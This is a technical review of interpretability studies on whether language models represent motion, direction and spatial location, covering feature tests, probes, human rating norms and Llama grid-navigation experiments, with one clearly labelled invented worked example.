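The influence J(t) of token t is the squared length of the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to that token's input vector. It measures how much the activation would change if that vector changed slightly. Dividing by the total turns the influences into shares that add up to 1, and nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

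p(t) = J(t) / Σ J

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If one token has all the influence, H is 0 bits. If one token has 90% and seven others share the rest equally, H is 0.75 bits. If eight tokens share the influence equally, H is 3 bits. Lin and colleagues usually averaged H over the 32 passages that activated a feature most strongly, using 128 tokens from each, so the maximum was 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, H was about 1 bit for a feature for the name "Robert" and about 5 bits for a feature for expressions of uncertainty.

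To check whether nonlocality is related to meaning, they repeated the injection test from Ma and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got nearly the same number of features in each class. Injected tokens tended to have less effect on features with higher nonlocality, with correlations of −0.39 to −0.46 across four layers. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

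Their paraphrase test has a useful control. It compares how much of a feature's activation survives a paraphrase with how much survives when the original words are in random order:

retention = (new activation − activation on unrelated text) / (original activation − activation on unrelated text)

robustness = median retention after paraphrase − median retention after shuffling

Shuffling the words of a text removes none of them, so a feature that depends on particular words should hold up better than one that depends on the situation described. Across 96 features, robustness to shuffling had a correlation of only 0.27 with nonlocality.

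These results come from a single model, and the classes overlap heavily. Token-driven features had an average nonlocality of 4.0 to 4.4 bits, and context-dependent ones 4.6 to 4.7. Even the token-driven averages correspond to an even spread over 16 tokens or more, so nonlocality can't classify a feature by itself. Nonlocality also tends to increase over the first half of a model's layers, which makes comparisons between layers misleading.

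Nonlocality is also hard to interpret for motion because one word can be nearly enough to establish what happens, as "climbed" is in "She climbed the ladder". A feature that does represent the situation could therefore have low nonlocality on that sentence, while a feature for formal prose might have high nonlocality because it depends on the whole paragraph. The measure would be more informative if researchers compared the same feature's nonlocality on that sentence and on a passage that only implies the climb.

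Nonlocality gives another reason not to rely on labels. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature labelled as phrases about quality, reliability or suitability had a nonlocality of 1.5 bits, while the three features with the most similar labels had between 3.9 and 4.5. A feature in the same dictionary labelled "references to distance and location" had a median of 3.5 bits. Its direction is close to that of a feature labelled as the relative timing of events, so "distance" may include distance in time. Lin and colleagues report no injection or paraphrase result for the distance feature.

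### What a feature makes the model write

Knowing what a feature promotes doesn't reveal what activates it, because a feature can respond to one thing and promote another. For example, one feature might detect the word "ladder" and make "climb" more likely, while another might detect climbing in any wording and make "top" more likely.

Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that another team's method had selected to help a model resist disguised harmful requests. Strengthening all 25 made the model resist far more of these requests. Yet 21 of the features had zero nonlocality, because they were active almost exclusively at the first position of a prompt. Strengthening only those 21 raised the share of safe responses from 51% to 91%, while strengthening the other four, which depended on the content, resulted in 50%, so the features that worked were apparently not detecting harmful intent.

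Neuronpedia's scores for promoted words, d · uₜ, ignore the layers between the feature and the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which takes those layers into account. A small change to the activation at position i changes the final activation at that position and at later positions j. The lens averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

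J = average of ∂h_final,ⱼ / ∂hᵢ, for j ≥ i

Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for token t is then

(J d) · uₜ

If J changed nothing, this score would equal the older one. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers but differ in earlier layers, where the older one often produces meaningless lists. The Jacobian lens could therefore give a more useful result for a feature like Llama's layer-19 "spatial movement or direction" feature, whose promoted words were only fragments. It also includes later positions, so it captures words that a feature makes more likely several tokens ahead.

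The lens works with single tokens, its results from roughly the first third of a model are mostly uninterpretable, and the part of an activation that it captures never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. It can also miss information that the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear in response to a question about when the events took place. Similarly, a motion feature could influence a story without making any direction word likely.

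The lens estimates what a feature promotes on average. Researchers have to remove the feature to test whether the model's output depends on it in a particular text. Cho and colleagues did this for single-token features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, removing the features lowered the model's scores for their tokens significantly more than removing comparable features did. The effects were often small. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing features from early layers mostly disturbed the layers that followed.

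The results also depended on the dictionary. The token stayed close to its previous rank after 96% to 98% of removals with the two Llama Scope dictionaries, compared with 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope on two Gemma 2 models. If removing a movement feature from Llama has little effect, other features may be compensating for its removal.

Cho and colleagues tested whether a feature was necessary by removing it and measuring how well the model could still predict the token that the feature detects. A feature for "up" counts as necessary if removing it makes "up" a less likely next word, but it might still have no role in computing a climber's position.

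### When a word and a situation share a feature

People use "up" to describe upward motion, so a good model should perhaps have one feature for both the word and the motion. Under the tests so far, that feature's response to the word would count as a sign that it doesn't represent the situation. Ma and colleagues accept the general point that words can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed.

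*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that such sharing occurs because attention and the final prediction step pass information on through linear operations. For the same operation to recover "France" from both "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", the two activations must share a component. It should therefore be possible to find the direction for the idea by using the word "France".

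Saurez and colleagues tested this with eight sets of categories, such as animals and emotions, using descriptions that never name the category. For four of the sets, they report how close each category's name was to the descriptions in Llama 3 8B. In those sets, 86% to 98% of attention heads produced vectors for the name that were closer to descriptions of that category than to descriptions of the others. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the descriptions alone and compared the 32 strongest features for each name with the 32 most common for its descriptions. The lists shared 15 features for mammals and 25 for reptiles. Some overlap would occur anyway, because every description in that set is about an animal.

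None of the eight sets concerns motion, and a word and its descriptions may share a representation more easily for a category like "reptile" than for an event. Direction words also have many more uses than "France". The study included one ambiguous word, "Apple", and found that its vector was related to descriptions of both the fruit and the company. If "up" behaves similarly, its activation could contain a component for rising even in "he gave up", which might make a feature respond weakly there.

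Injecting the token "up" would activate both a word detector and a shared feature, so this test can't distinguish them. A paraphrase that describes upward motion without the word would activate only the shared feature. The two tests are therefore most useful together.

| Inserting "up" activates it | Active on upward motion described without "up" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | word detector |
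| yes | yes | shared by the word and the situation |
| no | no | detector for one sense or phrase |
| no | yes | possible situation feature |

### A protocol for a motion feature

None of the studies above ran this pair of tests on a motion feature, though another team may have. The example below uses invented measurements to show how the tests could work for a feature labelled "upward movement".

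The researchers first write 50 sentences of each type in the table, varying the people, places and verbs, and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. They reword "'Up' has two letters" so the context comes before "up". They also add sentences about downward motion and sentences that imply a climb without using a direction word or a verb of motion.

| Example | Average highest activation (invented) |
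|---|---|
| She walked up the stairs | 8.0 |
| She climbed the ladder | 5.6 |
| By noon, the houses in the valley looked like toys | 4.1 |
| She slid down the pole | 0.6 |
| Prices went up | 4.8 |
| He gave up | 0.9 |
| The two-letter word on the sign was "up" | 0.7 |

These results rule out a detector for the word "up", which would respond in the last two rows and not to the ladder. They also rule out a feature for movement in general, which would respond to the pole. The response to prices is a problem for the label, because prices don't physically move.

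Next, the researchers insert "up" into 500 unrelated passages, keeping the same capitalisation and preceding space. The average activation rises from 0.9 to 1.2, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.0 (all invented):

d = (1.2 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.15

This is below 0.2, so the feature counts as context-dependent. Inserting a common word such as "at" into another 500 passages would show whether this small rise is due to "up".

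For the paraphrase test, they rewrite passages about climbing without the feature's favourite words and have people confirm that the climb is still there. They also shuffle the words of the originals. In a typical passage, the original activation is 8.0, the paraphrase 5.0, the shuffled version 2.0 and unrelated text 0.5 (again invented):

retention after paraphrase = (5.0 − 0.5) / (8.0 − 0.5) = 0.60

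retention after shuffling = (2.0 − 0.5) / (8.0 − 0.5) = 0.20

The difference of 0.40 suggests that the feature follows the meaning more than the words. Based on the two tests alone, it would be a possible situation feature for upward motion.

The researchers then follow up on the prices by using a language model to search for counterexamples. Suppose the feature's highest activation on real climbs is 12.0. By the thresholds of Ma and colleagues, a passage without a climb is a counterexample if it activates the feature above 6.0, and a paraphrase of a climb is one if it activates the feature below 0.6. The search turns up "Profits soared to a record" at 7.1 and "Her spirits lifted" at 6.3, but none of the model's paraphrases falls below 0.6. The researchers should change the label to something like "rising, literal or figurative".

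Researchers can test whether the model uses the feature by removing it while the model reads "She climbed the ladder. She is now" and comparing the scores for "higher" and "lower" as the next word. In an invented example, removing the feature cuts the lead of "higher" from 2.0 to 1.2, while removing another feature of similar strength cuts it only to 1.9. The model would then be using the feature to work out the result of the climb, with other features supplying the rest of the lead. Repeating the test with "Prices went up. They are now" would show whether the model relies on the same feature when nothing physical has moved.

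## Verbs that imply a direction without naming one

"The diver sank", "The crane lifted the crate" and "The crowd fled" describe movement down, up and away without using those words. A feature that responds to the first sentence therefore can't be detecting only the token "down". These verbs also have fewer unrelated uses than direction words. "Down" appears in "write it down", "calm down" and "the server is down", while "sink" usually means to get lower, at least figuratively.

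The verbs don't rule out every lexical explanation, because a feature might simply detect "sank". Researchers therefore need several verbs that imply the same direction, such as "sank", "plummeted" and "descended", so that they can find a feature or train a probe with some and test it on the rest. It could still succeed on the new verbs because verbs with similar meanings often have similar input vectors, before any layer has processed the sentence. Running the same probe on the input vectors would show how much the layers add.

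The activation at "sank" may also reflect a prediction that "down" comes next, because people often write "sank down". Measuring at the full stop of "The diver sank to the seabed." avoids most of this problem, since "down" rarely starts a sentence.

Verbs also differ in who or what moves. When a crane lifts a crate, the crate rises and the operator stays in the cab. "Fled" fixes the direction only relative to the danger, so a crowd can flee in any compass direction.

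### Manner verbs and path verbs

Linguists distinguish manner verbs like "crawl" and "swim", which describe how something moves, from path verbs like "enter" and "descend", which describe where it goes. *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2016) illustrates the difference with "The ball rolled" and "The ball crossed the room". Other words can supply what the verb leaves out, as in "The ball rolled across the room" or "The ball crossed the room rolling".

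Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy express the difference as conditions on each step of the movement, and use such conditions to animate a ball in a game engine. For "roll", every step takes the ball farther from its starting point and turns it further. For "cross", every step takes the ball farther from its starting point and leaves it closer to a target than it was at the start. "Enter" requires a particular place D, and the movement continues until the ball's location matches it:

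loc ≠ D, loc ≠ D, …, loc = D

The verbs therefore support different conclusions about where the ball is.

| Sentence | What changes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The ball rolled | location and orientation | direction and end point |
| The ball slid | location only | direction and end point |
| The ball entered the room | location, which is now inside the room | how the ball moved |
| The ball sank | height, which is now lower | how far it went |

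"Rolled" is a useful control because it describes movement without a direction. A feature for physical movement should respond to both "rolled" and "sank", while a feature for downward motion should respond only to "sank". If the model keeps track of location, it should represent a definite new place for the ball after "entered", but after "rolled" it should represent only that the ball is no longer in its old place.

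### Thirty verbs and four directions

Some linguists and psychologists think people also use spatial patterns, which they call image schemas, to understand abstract verbs. According to *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (2025), the philosopher Mark Johnson introduced the term in 1987 for recurring patterns that people abstract from bodily experience. One is PATH, which combines with OBJECT and CONTAINER to describe going into something. On this theory, a person who reads that Alice is older than Bill and Charles is younger than Bill mentally places the three along a line. Another is VERTICALITY, which people learn from standing upright and reuse in phrases like "she ranks high".

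Richardson and colleagues tested the idea in 2001 with 30 verbs, some concrete ("pushed") and some abstract ("obeyed"). They showed 173 US undergraduates each verb placed between a circle and a square, and asked which of four pictures fitted it best. Each picture showed the same two shapes with an arrow pointing up, down, left or right.

In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) repeated the task with models that are now several generations old. They offered the four choices as words, arrow characters or the original pictures. The models tended to pick whichever option came first, so the researchers ran all 24 orders for every verb. They then used a rank correlation to compare how often people and models chose a vertical direction.

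| Model | Words | Arrows | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 0.54 | 0.79 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.59 | 0.51 | – |
| GPT-3, base version | 0.68 | 0.16 | – |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.68 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | – |
| GPT-4 with vision | – | – | 0.56 |
| IDEFICS 80B, two versions | – | – | 0.00 and −0.01 |

The correlations for horizontal choices are nearly the same, which is unsurprising because an answer that isn't vertical is usually horizontal.

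The comparison groups "up" with "down" and "left" with "right", so a model that chose "up" for "sank" would score as well as one that chose "down". Wicke and Wachowiak first analysed all four directions separately, but this weakened the correlations, since left and right depend on which shape stands for the person acting. The correlations also combine concrete and abstract verbs, so strong agreement on verbs like "pushed" could hide weak agreement on verbs like "obeyed", for which image schema theory's prediction is more surprising.

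Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a model has an internal feature for direction. A model could choose "up" for "lifted" because the two words often occur together in its training text. The arrows make that shortcut harder, but text also associates "↑" with "up". The question also introduces the four directions, so the model may work out the answer only when asked, and represent no direction while reading a story in which a crane lifts a crate.

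Poor agreement doesn't show that a feature is missing either. The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.68 with words and 0.16 with arrows for the same verbs. With arrows, it chose "↑" for most verbs regardless of the order. It evidently had some information about the verbs that it failed to apply to the arrows.

### Human ratings of motion

A more direct approach is to have people rate how strongly words involve movement and test whether a probe can predict the ratings from a model's activations. Many of these studies use ratings that Binder and colleagues published in 2016, which cover 535 English words and 65 attributes on a scale from 0 to 6. Four attributes are especially relevant: Motion (visible movement), Path (a change of location along some direction), Toward (movement toward oneself) and Away (movement away from oneself). No attribute distinguishes up from down, so "rose" and "sank" could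 have the same ratings on all four.

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attributes but doesn't read activations. It prompts four open models to rate a word on each attribute and averages the answers, so its results are behavioural evidence, like the choices of arrows. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.77 with human ratings of single words. That figure covers all the attributes together, so agreement on Motion or Path could be higher or lower.

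Kolling and colleagues also tested whether context changes the ratings. They collected nearly 12,000 judgements from 921 people, who rated an attribute of a word shown alone, in a sentence meant to weaken that attribute, or in one meant to strengthen it. For the Motion of "bus", the sentences were "The bus was parked at the station" and "The bus sped down the highway". Across 323 word–attribute pairs, the average human rating was 2.67 in the weakening sentences, 3.23 for the word alone and 4.23 in the strengthening sentences. The models' averages were lower but followed the same order, at 1.58, 2.18 and 3.54.

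This shows that the models' answers depend on context. But for motion, the relevant context may be a single verb, because "sped" and "parked" are enough to tell the two bus sentences apart. The sentence with "sped" also contains "down", although the highway may be flat. The context test left out Toward and Away because too few words had low, middling or high ratings on them.

### Reading the ratings from activations

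Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, predicted the Binder ratings from activations. They collected 250 sentences for each word, averaged the word's activations across them, and trained a small neural network to predict each attribute. The models were GPT-2 and three models that can use context on both sides of a word: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The average R² over the 65 attributes ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 with the best layer for each attribute. R² was about 0.8 for Shape but only about 0.3 for Slow, which refers to slow visible movement and was among the harder attributes to predict. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) mapped BERT and a range of older word representations onto the same attributes.

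Most of this information seems to come from the word itself. Turton and colleagues also tested Numberbatch, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and it scored 0.65. Context did help, as the score for the large version of BERT rose from 0.69 to 0.74 when they replaced the random sentences with ten that matched the rated sense of each word.

A high score for Motion could also have a grammatical cause. Only 62 of Binder's 535 words are verbs, but Kolling and colleagues note that Motion ratings vary with whether a word is a verb. A probe that recognised verbs could therefore explain part of the variation in Motion without distinguishing "sank" from "rolled". Testing the probe on verbs alone would remove this advantage.

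*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared words in context with isolated words more directly. One test used human ratings of ambiguous words in particular sentences, covering 11 kinds of sensory and bodily experience. Others used verb labels, including whether a verb is dynamic or static and whether the event has a natural end point (telicity), as entering a room does and rolling doesn't. The probes used final-layer activations at the word being tested.

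| What the probe predicts | Model | Word alone | Word in its sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sensorimotor ratings (average correlation) | Sheared-Llama 1.3B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 11 sensorimotor ratings (average correlation) | BERT base | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Dynamic or static verb (accuracy) | Sheared-Llama 1.3B | 100% | 100% |
| Telicity (accuracy) | Sheared-Llama 1.3B | 75% | 82% |

For the sensorimotor ratings, the isolated word accounts for most of the score. The average score also includes ratings for senses such as hearing, so it may not reflect how well the probe predicts ratings related to movement. A sharper test would compare two sentences that use the same word and check whether the difference between the predicted ratings matches the difference between the human ratings, since a probe that relied on the word alone would predict no difference.

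The dynamic verbs show that information about a verb can spread to other tokens. In the test's five-word sentences, the probe was right 99.8% of the time at the word after the verb and 97.3% of the time at the object. At words before the verb, it was close to chance for Sheared-Llama, a GPT-style model. So later tokens could in principle carry the direction implied by "sank". But the probe might be recovering which verb appeared, and the verb alone was enough for a perfect score.

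Research on larger vocabularies also suggests that single words carry much of the information. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) predicted the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, which rate nearly 40,000 English words on 11 dimensions. One dimension, action with the foot or leg, is related to walking and running but not to their direction. With BERT's representations of isolated words, the average squared error was 0.016, which is 43% lower than the 0.028 from always guessing the average rating. Word2Vec, an older method that ignores the surrounding sentence, did about as well, at 0.015.

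The predictions beat the average on all 11 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues then asked 281 students to match invented words, such as "sweadles", to the dimensions. The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions on six dimensions, which did not include foot and leg. The model's knowledge of leg movement may therefore come from familiar words rather than from how a word looks or sounds.

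It is hard to be sure that newer models were trained only on text. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses static word vectors partly because large language models may have learned from images or from data that overlap with the test. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trains models directly on human ratings, so good predictions from those models would not show what they had learned from ordinary text.

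### Rising spirits and roads that run

"Her spirits rose" contains a motion verb, but nothing moves. "The road runs along the coast" uses a motion verb to describe a still scene, which linguists often call fictive motion. Both sentences separate the verb from the physical event without using a direction word. The next table compares the four hypotheses from the start of the report with a fifth possibility, a schema feature that responds to anything upward, physical or not.

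| Sentence | Word detector for "rose" | Sense detector for physical rising | Situation feature for upward motion | State variable for height | Schema feature for "upward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon rose | responds | responds | responds | rises | responds |
| The balloon gained height | quiet | quiet | responds | rises | responds |
| Her spirits rose | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged | responds |
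| The path rose to the ridge | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged | responds |
| She bought a rose | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged | quiet |

The sense detector misses "gained height" because it depends on the word "rose". In the table, height means the height of something moving. The sentence about the path still contains spatial information, because the ridge must be higher than the start of the path. A feature that represents the layout of a scene could reasonably respond to that sentence, and one that represents orientation could reasonably respond to "The road runs north". These responses would be errors only if the feature were supposed to represent movement.

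Image schema theory predicts the last column. In the previous section's invented example, a response to "Her spirits lifted" counted against the label "upward movement". Under this theory, that response would be evidence that the model uses one representation for both literal and metaphorical rising. Common metaphors are weak evidence of this, however, because "rose" appears so often with prices and moods that a model could learn those uses separately. A less familiar metaphor, such as "Her hopes took the lift to the top floor", would be more informative.

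Wicke and Wachowiak also collected behavioural evidence on still scenes. They asked models to rate how strongly 32 phrases with "stand" relate to VERTICALITY, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69. When a synonym replaced "stand", as in "pass the test of time", the correlation was 0.70, so the agreement didn't depend on that word. But GPT-4 gave "the barometer stands at 30 inches" a 1, while people gave it 4.71 on average. Some of the gap may come from the format, because GPT-4 rated one phrase at a time and people could compare phrases.

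Turton and colleagues used their trained networks to predict attributes for words in sentences, including two sentences in which human raters judged that "caught" had the same sense. For one of them, the networks predicted higher values for human-like body parts and living movement, which fits someone physically catching something better than something catching fire. This single example suggests that a verb's physical meaning can influence its activation even in a figurative use, but it doesn't involve direction. None of the activation studies above reports comparing literal and figurative motion verbs, though other researchers may have done so.

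For some verbs, researchers would have to measure activations after the object. In a GPT-style model, the activations at "lifted" are identical in "He lifted the ban" and "He lifted the box" because they depend only on the text up to that point.

Steering could test whether literal and figurative rising share a representation that affects the output. Researchers would subtract the activations for "The balloon descended" from those for "The balloon ascended", average this difference with those from other literal pairs, and add the resulting vector while the model processes "Her spirits changed. She felt". If "happier" became more likely relative to "sadder", the vector would represent something that applies to moods as well as literal motion. The literal pairs should leave out "rose" and "sank", which often appear in the model's training text in sentences about moods. The researchers should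 also try a vector from pairs such as "good" and "bad", because "up" words tend to be positive, and a shared representation of pleasantness could produce the same result.

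## Location in Llama models: relation words and six descriptions of one grid

Climbing or walking changes where someone is, so a model that follows motion needs some way to represent location. Two studies looked for such a representation in Llama models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used a single sentence pattern to describe how two objects are arranged. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) described the same small grid in six ways, from coordinates to prose. The difference matters because a probe trained on one wording may detect only that wording, not location.

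### One sentence pattern and six relations

Tehenan and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They filled the pattern "The X is [relation] the Y" with 61 nouns and six relations to make sentences like "The mug is above the plate". They trained a linear probe to identify the relation in each sentence from the model's activations. Its accuracy was 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24.

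This score is weak evidence that the model represents space, because every sentence contains the relation word. A probe that received only a list of the words in each sentence would also be right every time. Testing on unfamiliar nouns wouldn't help, since the relation words stay the same.

The relation label also differs from the arrangement of the objects:

| Sentence | Relation label | Higher object |
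|---|---|---|
| The mug is above the plate | above | mug |
| The plate is below the mug | below | mug |
| The plate is above the mug | above | plate |
| The mug is resting on the plate | none of the six | mug |

The first two sentences describe the same scene, but the probe must put them in different classes. It must put the first and third in the same class, although the objects have swapped places. A probe for the higher object would have to do the opposite. It could not do so from a list of the words alone, because "The mug is above the plate" and "The plate is above the mug" contain the same words.

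Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple properties of the text already allow, such as which words or letters it contains. The ceiling is the best score that the full text allows. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the relation sentences, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so no probe score could show that the model represents anything beyond the words.

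Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to predict the coordinates of named places from Llama 2's activations. Garg found that short letter sequences in the names already predict the coordinates of places worldwide with an R² of 0.61, and that the published probes explain 63% to 77% of the remaining variance. Within New York City, letter sequences alone reach an R² of 0.33. The published probes score 0.22 there for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter one, so these scores are not evidence that the models represent a map of the city.

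In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used a different baseline for the same worldwide places. He averaged static word vectors, such as Word2Vec's, and got an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Llama 2 reached 0.88 to 0.91. Where he could examine this advantage, most of it came from putting places in the right country. Every representation he tested ordered places poorly within a country.

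A model's activations can contain less information about a spatial relation than the words do. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probes the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. On the study's score for spatial relations, a linear probe on the caption's word list reached 0.359. A linear probe on CLIP's last layer reached 0.066, and a nonlinear probe reached at most 0.214, even in the early layers. Tehenan and colleagues' perfect accuracy shows that Llama doesn't lose the relation word in this way, which is a much weaker finding than showing that Llama has a model of space.

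### Do opposites point in opposite directions?

The probe learns one weight vector for each relation, and Tehenan and colleagues claim that the vectors for opposite relations are roughly each other's negatives:

w_below ≈ −w_above

They test this with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the claim is right, the cosine between w_above and w_below should be close to −1. But the values they report for opposites are positive, which taken literally would mean that "above" and "below" point in similar directions. They probably compared one vector with the negative of the other, in which case a reported value of c means that the actual cosine is −c.

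Even so, zero is the wrong baseline. Suppose the probe is an ordinary six-way classifier. Adding the same vector to all six weight vectors would change none of its predictions, and standard training keeps their sum close to where it started, near zero. If K vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average cosine is

−1 / (K − 1)

With six relations, the average cosine between pairs is −0.2. Pairs that aren't opposites, such as "above" and "left", would therefore also have a negative cosine on average, as would pairs among six unrelated words. In a table with reversed signs, opposites should score well above 0.2, and well above other pairs, before the result is treated as evidence about meaning.

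Opposite weights could also arise because two relations have similar activations. "Above" and "below" occur in much the same sentences, so a model may represent them similarly in most ways. A probe trained to tell them apart will put opposite weights on the few features that differ.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* re-examines reports that related concepts form right angles and regular shapes inside language models. It concludes that such patterns arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions, and that they appear even for concepts that should not have them.

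### Adding "above" and "right"

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether relations combine by addition. If they do, the vector for a diagonal relation, such as "diagonally above and to the right of", should resemble the sum of the vectors for its parts:

w_diagonal ≈ w_above + w_right

In the full activation space, the cosine between the two sides averaged 0.40. After projection to a few dimensions, it averaged 0.99.

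The first figure is far from a match but also far from chance. An activation in this model has 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The sum and the diagonal therefore have something in common, but it may be only the words, since the diagonal phrase contains both "above" and "right".

The second figure is so high mainly because the projection removes the parts of the vectors that disagree. Let s be the sum, d the diagonal, and s′ and d′ what remains of them after projection. If the removed parts are roughly perpendicular to each other, then

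cos(s, d) ≈ cos(s′, d′) × (‖s′‖ / ‖s‖) × (‖d′‖ / ‖d‖)

The last two factors are the fractions of the vectors' lengths that remain after projection. Their product has to be about 0.40 / 0.99, or 0.40. If both vectors shrink equally, each keeps about 40% of its squared length and loses 60%. The cosine doesn't reflect this loss because it ignores length.

Getting close to 1 is also much easier in two dimensions. Suppose the projection leaves one axis for up and down and another for left and right, and that the sum points equally up and right, at (1, 1). A diagonal vector with any positive amount of each will score at least 0.71. One at (3, 4) is visibly off the 45-degree line, but its cosine with (1, 1) is

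(3 + 4) / (5 × √2) = 0.99

The same vector scaled down to (0.03, 0.04) would also get 0.99, even if it had large values in thousands of discarded dimensions.

The dimensions weren't chosen independently of the probe vectors either. Tehenan and colleagues found them by fitting principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to four of those vectors. Three directions are always enough to reproduce every difference among four vectors, so the analysis would find a low-dimensional structure whatever the vectors meant. A fairer test would choose the dimensions using one set of sentences and measure the cosine on another. It would also include a non-spatial comparison, such as whether the vectors for "older than" and "richer than" add up to the vector for "older and richer than". If that sum also reached 0.99, the spatial result would reflect how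 phrases combine in general.

### Steering towards a relation

Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model towards each of the six relations 100 times, counting an attempt as a success if the output contained the matching relation word. Of the 600 attempts, 446 succeeded. Steering worked only 5 times out of 100 for "behind", but 441 times out of 500 (88%) for the other five relations.

The directions clearly influence the model's choice of word in most cases, but a word match can't show more than that. A stricter test would steer the model while it reads about a mug and a plate, then ask which would get wet first in the rain. Only that answer would be scored, not the relation word, so the model would have to use the changed arrangement.

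The direction for "behind" is also readable but has little effect on the output. The probe recognised all six relations perfectly, yet steering almost never produced the word.

Tehenan and colleagues also ran analyses on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen3-1.7B. Testing more models can show that the pattern is common, but if the sentences name the relation, it is still unclear what the pattern represents. The study's definition of a spatial world model also excludes rotation, distances and directions, and none of its experiments involves movement.

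### One grid in six formats

Martorell gave Llama models a navigation task. An agent and a goal started at least two steps apart on a 5×5 grid, and the model had ten moves to bring the agent to the goal. At every step, the model received the current state and answered UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. The state came in one of six formats, which all contained the same information.

| Class | Formats | How the text gives the location | Layer where probes did best |
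|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | JSON, chess notation | coordinates for agent and goal | about 5 |
| Topographic | symbol grid, word grid | a grid laid out in characters or words | about 10 |
| Textual | row description, column description | prose | about 5 |

The format strongly affected performance. Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON but only 30% with the symbol grid, its best format without coordinates. The 90-billion-parameter model reached 98% with JSON.

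Newer models have shown similar gaps. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the same mazes both as a list of connected cells and as a drawn grid. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of the smaller mazes from the list and 16% to 34% from the drawing. They conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models. But a model that can form a good internal map of a maze could still fail to form one from a drawing, so success rates alone can't settle whether models have spatial world models.

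### Probes that fail in another format

Martorell therefore trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Each probe predicted 50 numbers, two for each of the 25 cells, which recorded whether the agent was there and whether the goal was there. He trained a separate probe for every combination of layer and format. Each did better on new examples in its own format than probes trained on shuffled answers.

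Probes trained on one format did very badly on others. The colour scale for the average R² stops at −15, which means a squared error 16 times that of always guessing the mean. The drop was smaller between two formats of the same class, such as JSON and chess notation. Transfer was generally better in the last layer than on average, but even there only the tests within a single format beat the shuffled versions.

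This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the model converts every description into the same map and that a simple probe can read it anywhere. It is weaker evidence against a shared map in general, for two reasons.

One is overfitting. Each probe had 4,096 inputs but at most 500 training examples, from 50 trials per format with 3 to 10 steps each. A linear regression with more inputs than examples can usually fit any answers, and every probe fit its training data perfectly. The probes probably relied on many incidental features of their training format, which would have made their predictions poor on other formats even if the model also had a shared map.

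The other is that R² penalises a constant error. If the agent visits all cells equally often, it is in any given cell 4% of the time, and the variance of that yes-or-no value is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Now suppose a change of format adds 0.8 to every prediction of an otherwise perfect probe:

R² = 1 − 0.8² / 0.0384 = −15.7

The predictions would still rise and fall exactly with the agent's presence. Subtracting each format's average activation before testing would remove this kind of error, and a stronger penalty on large weights would reduce the overfitting.

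### Single units that track position in every format

Martorell also tested the individual numbers in the activations, which he calls units. The model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in total. For each format, he checked whether each unit's value as the model produced its answer correlated with the agent's position.

With so many tests, thousands of units would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Martorell used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a unit's original p-value had to be below about 0.0000004 to pass. He kept only the units that passed in all six formats.

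| Property | Units significant in all six formats | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in one particular cell | 0 | – |
| Agent's x coordinate | 448 | mostly middle and deeper layers |
| Agent's y coordinate | 258 | mostly the earliest layers |
| Agent in a border cell | 373 | mostly layers 8 to 18 |
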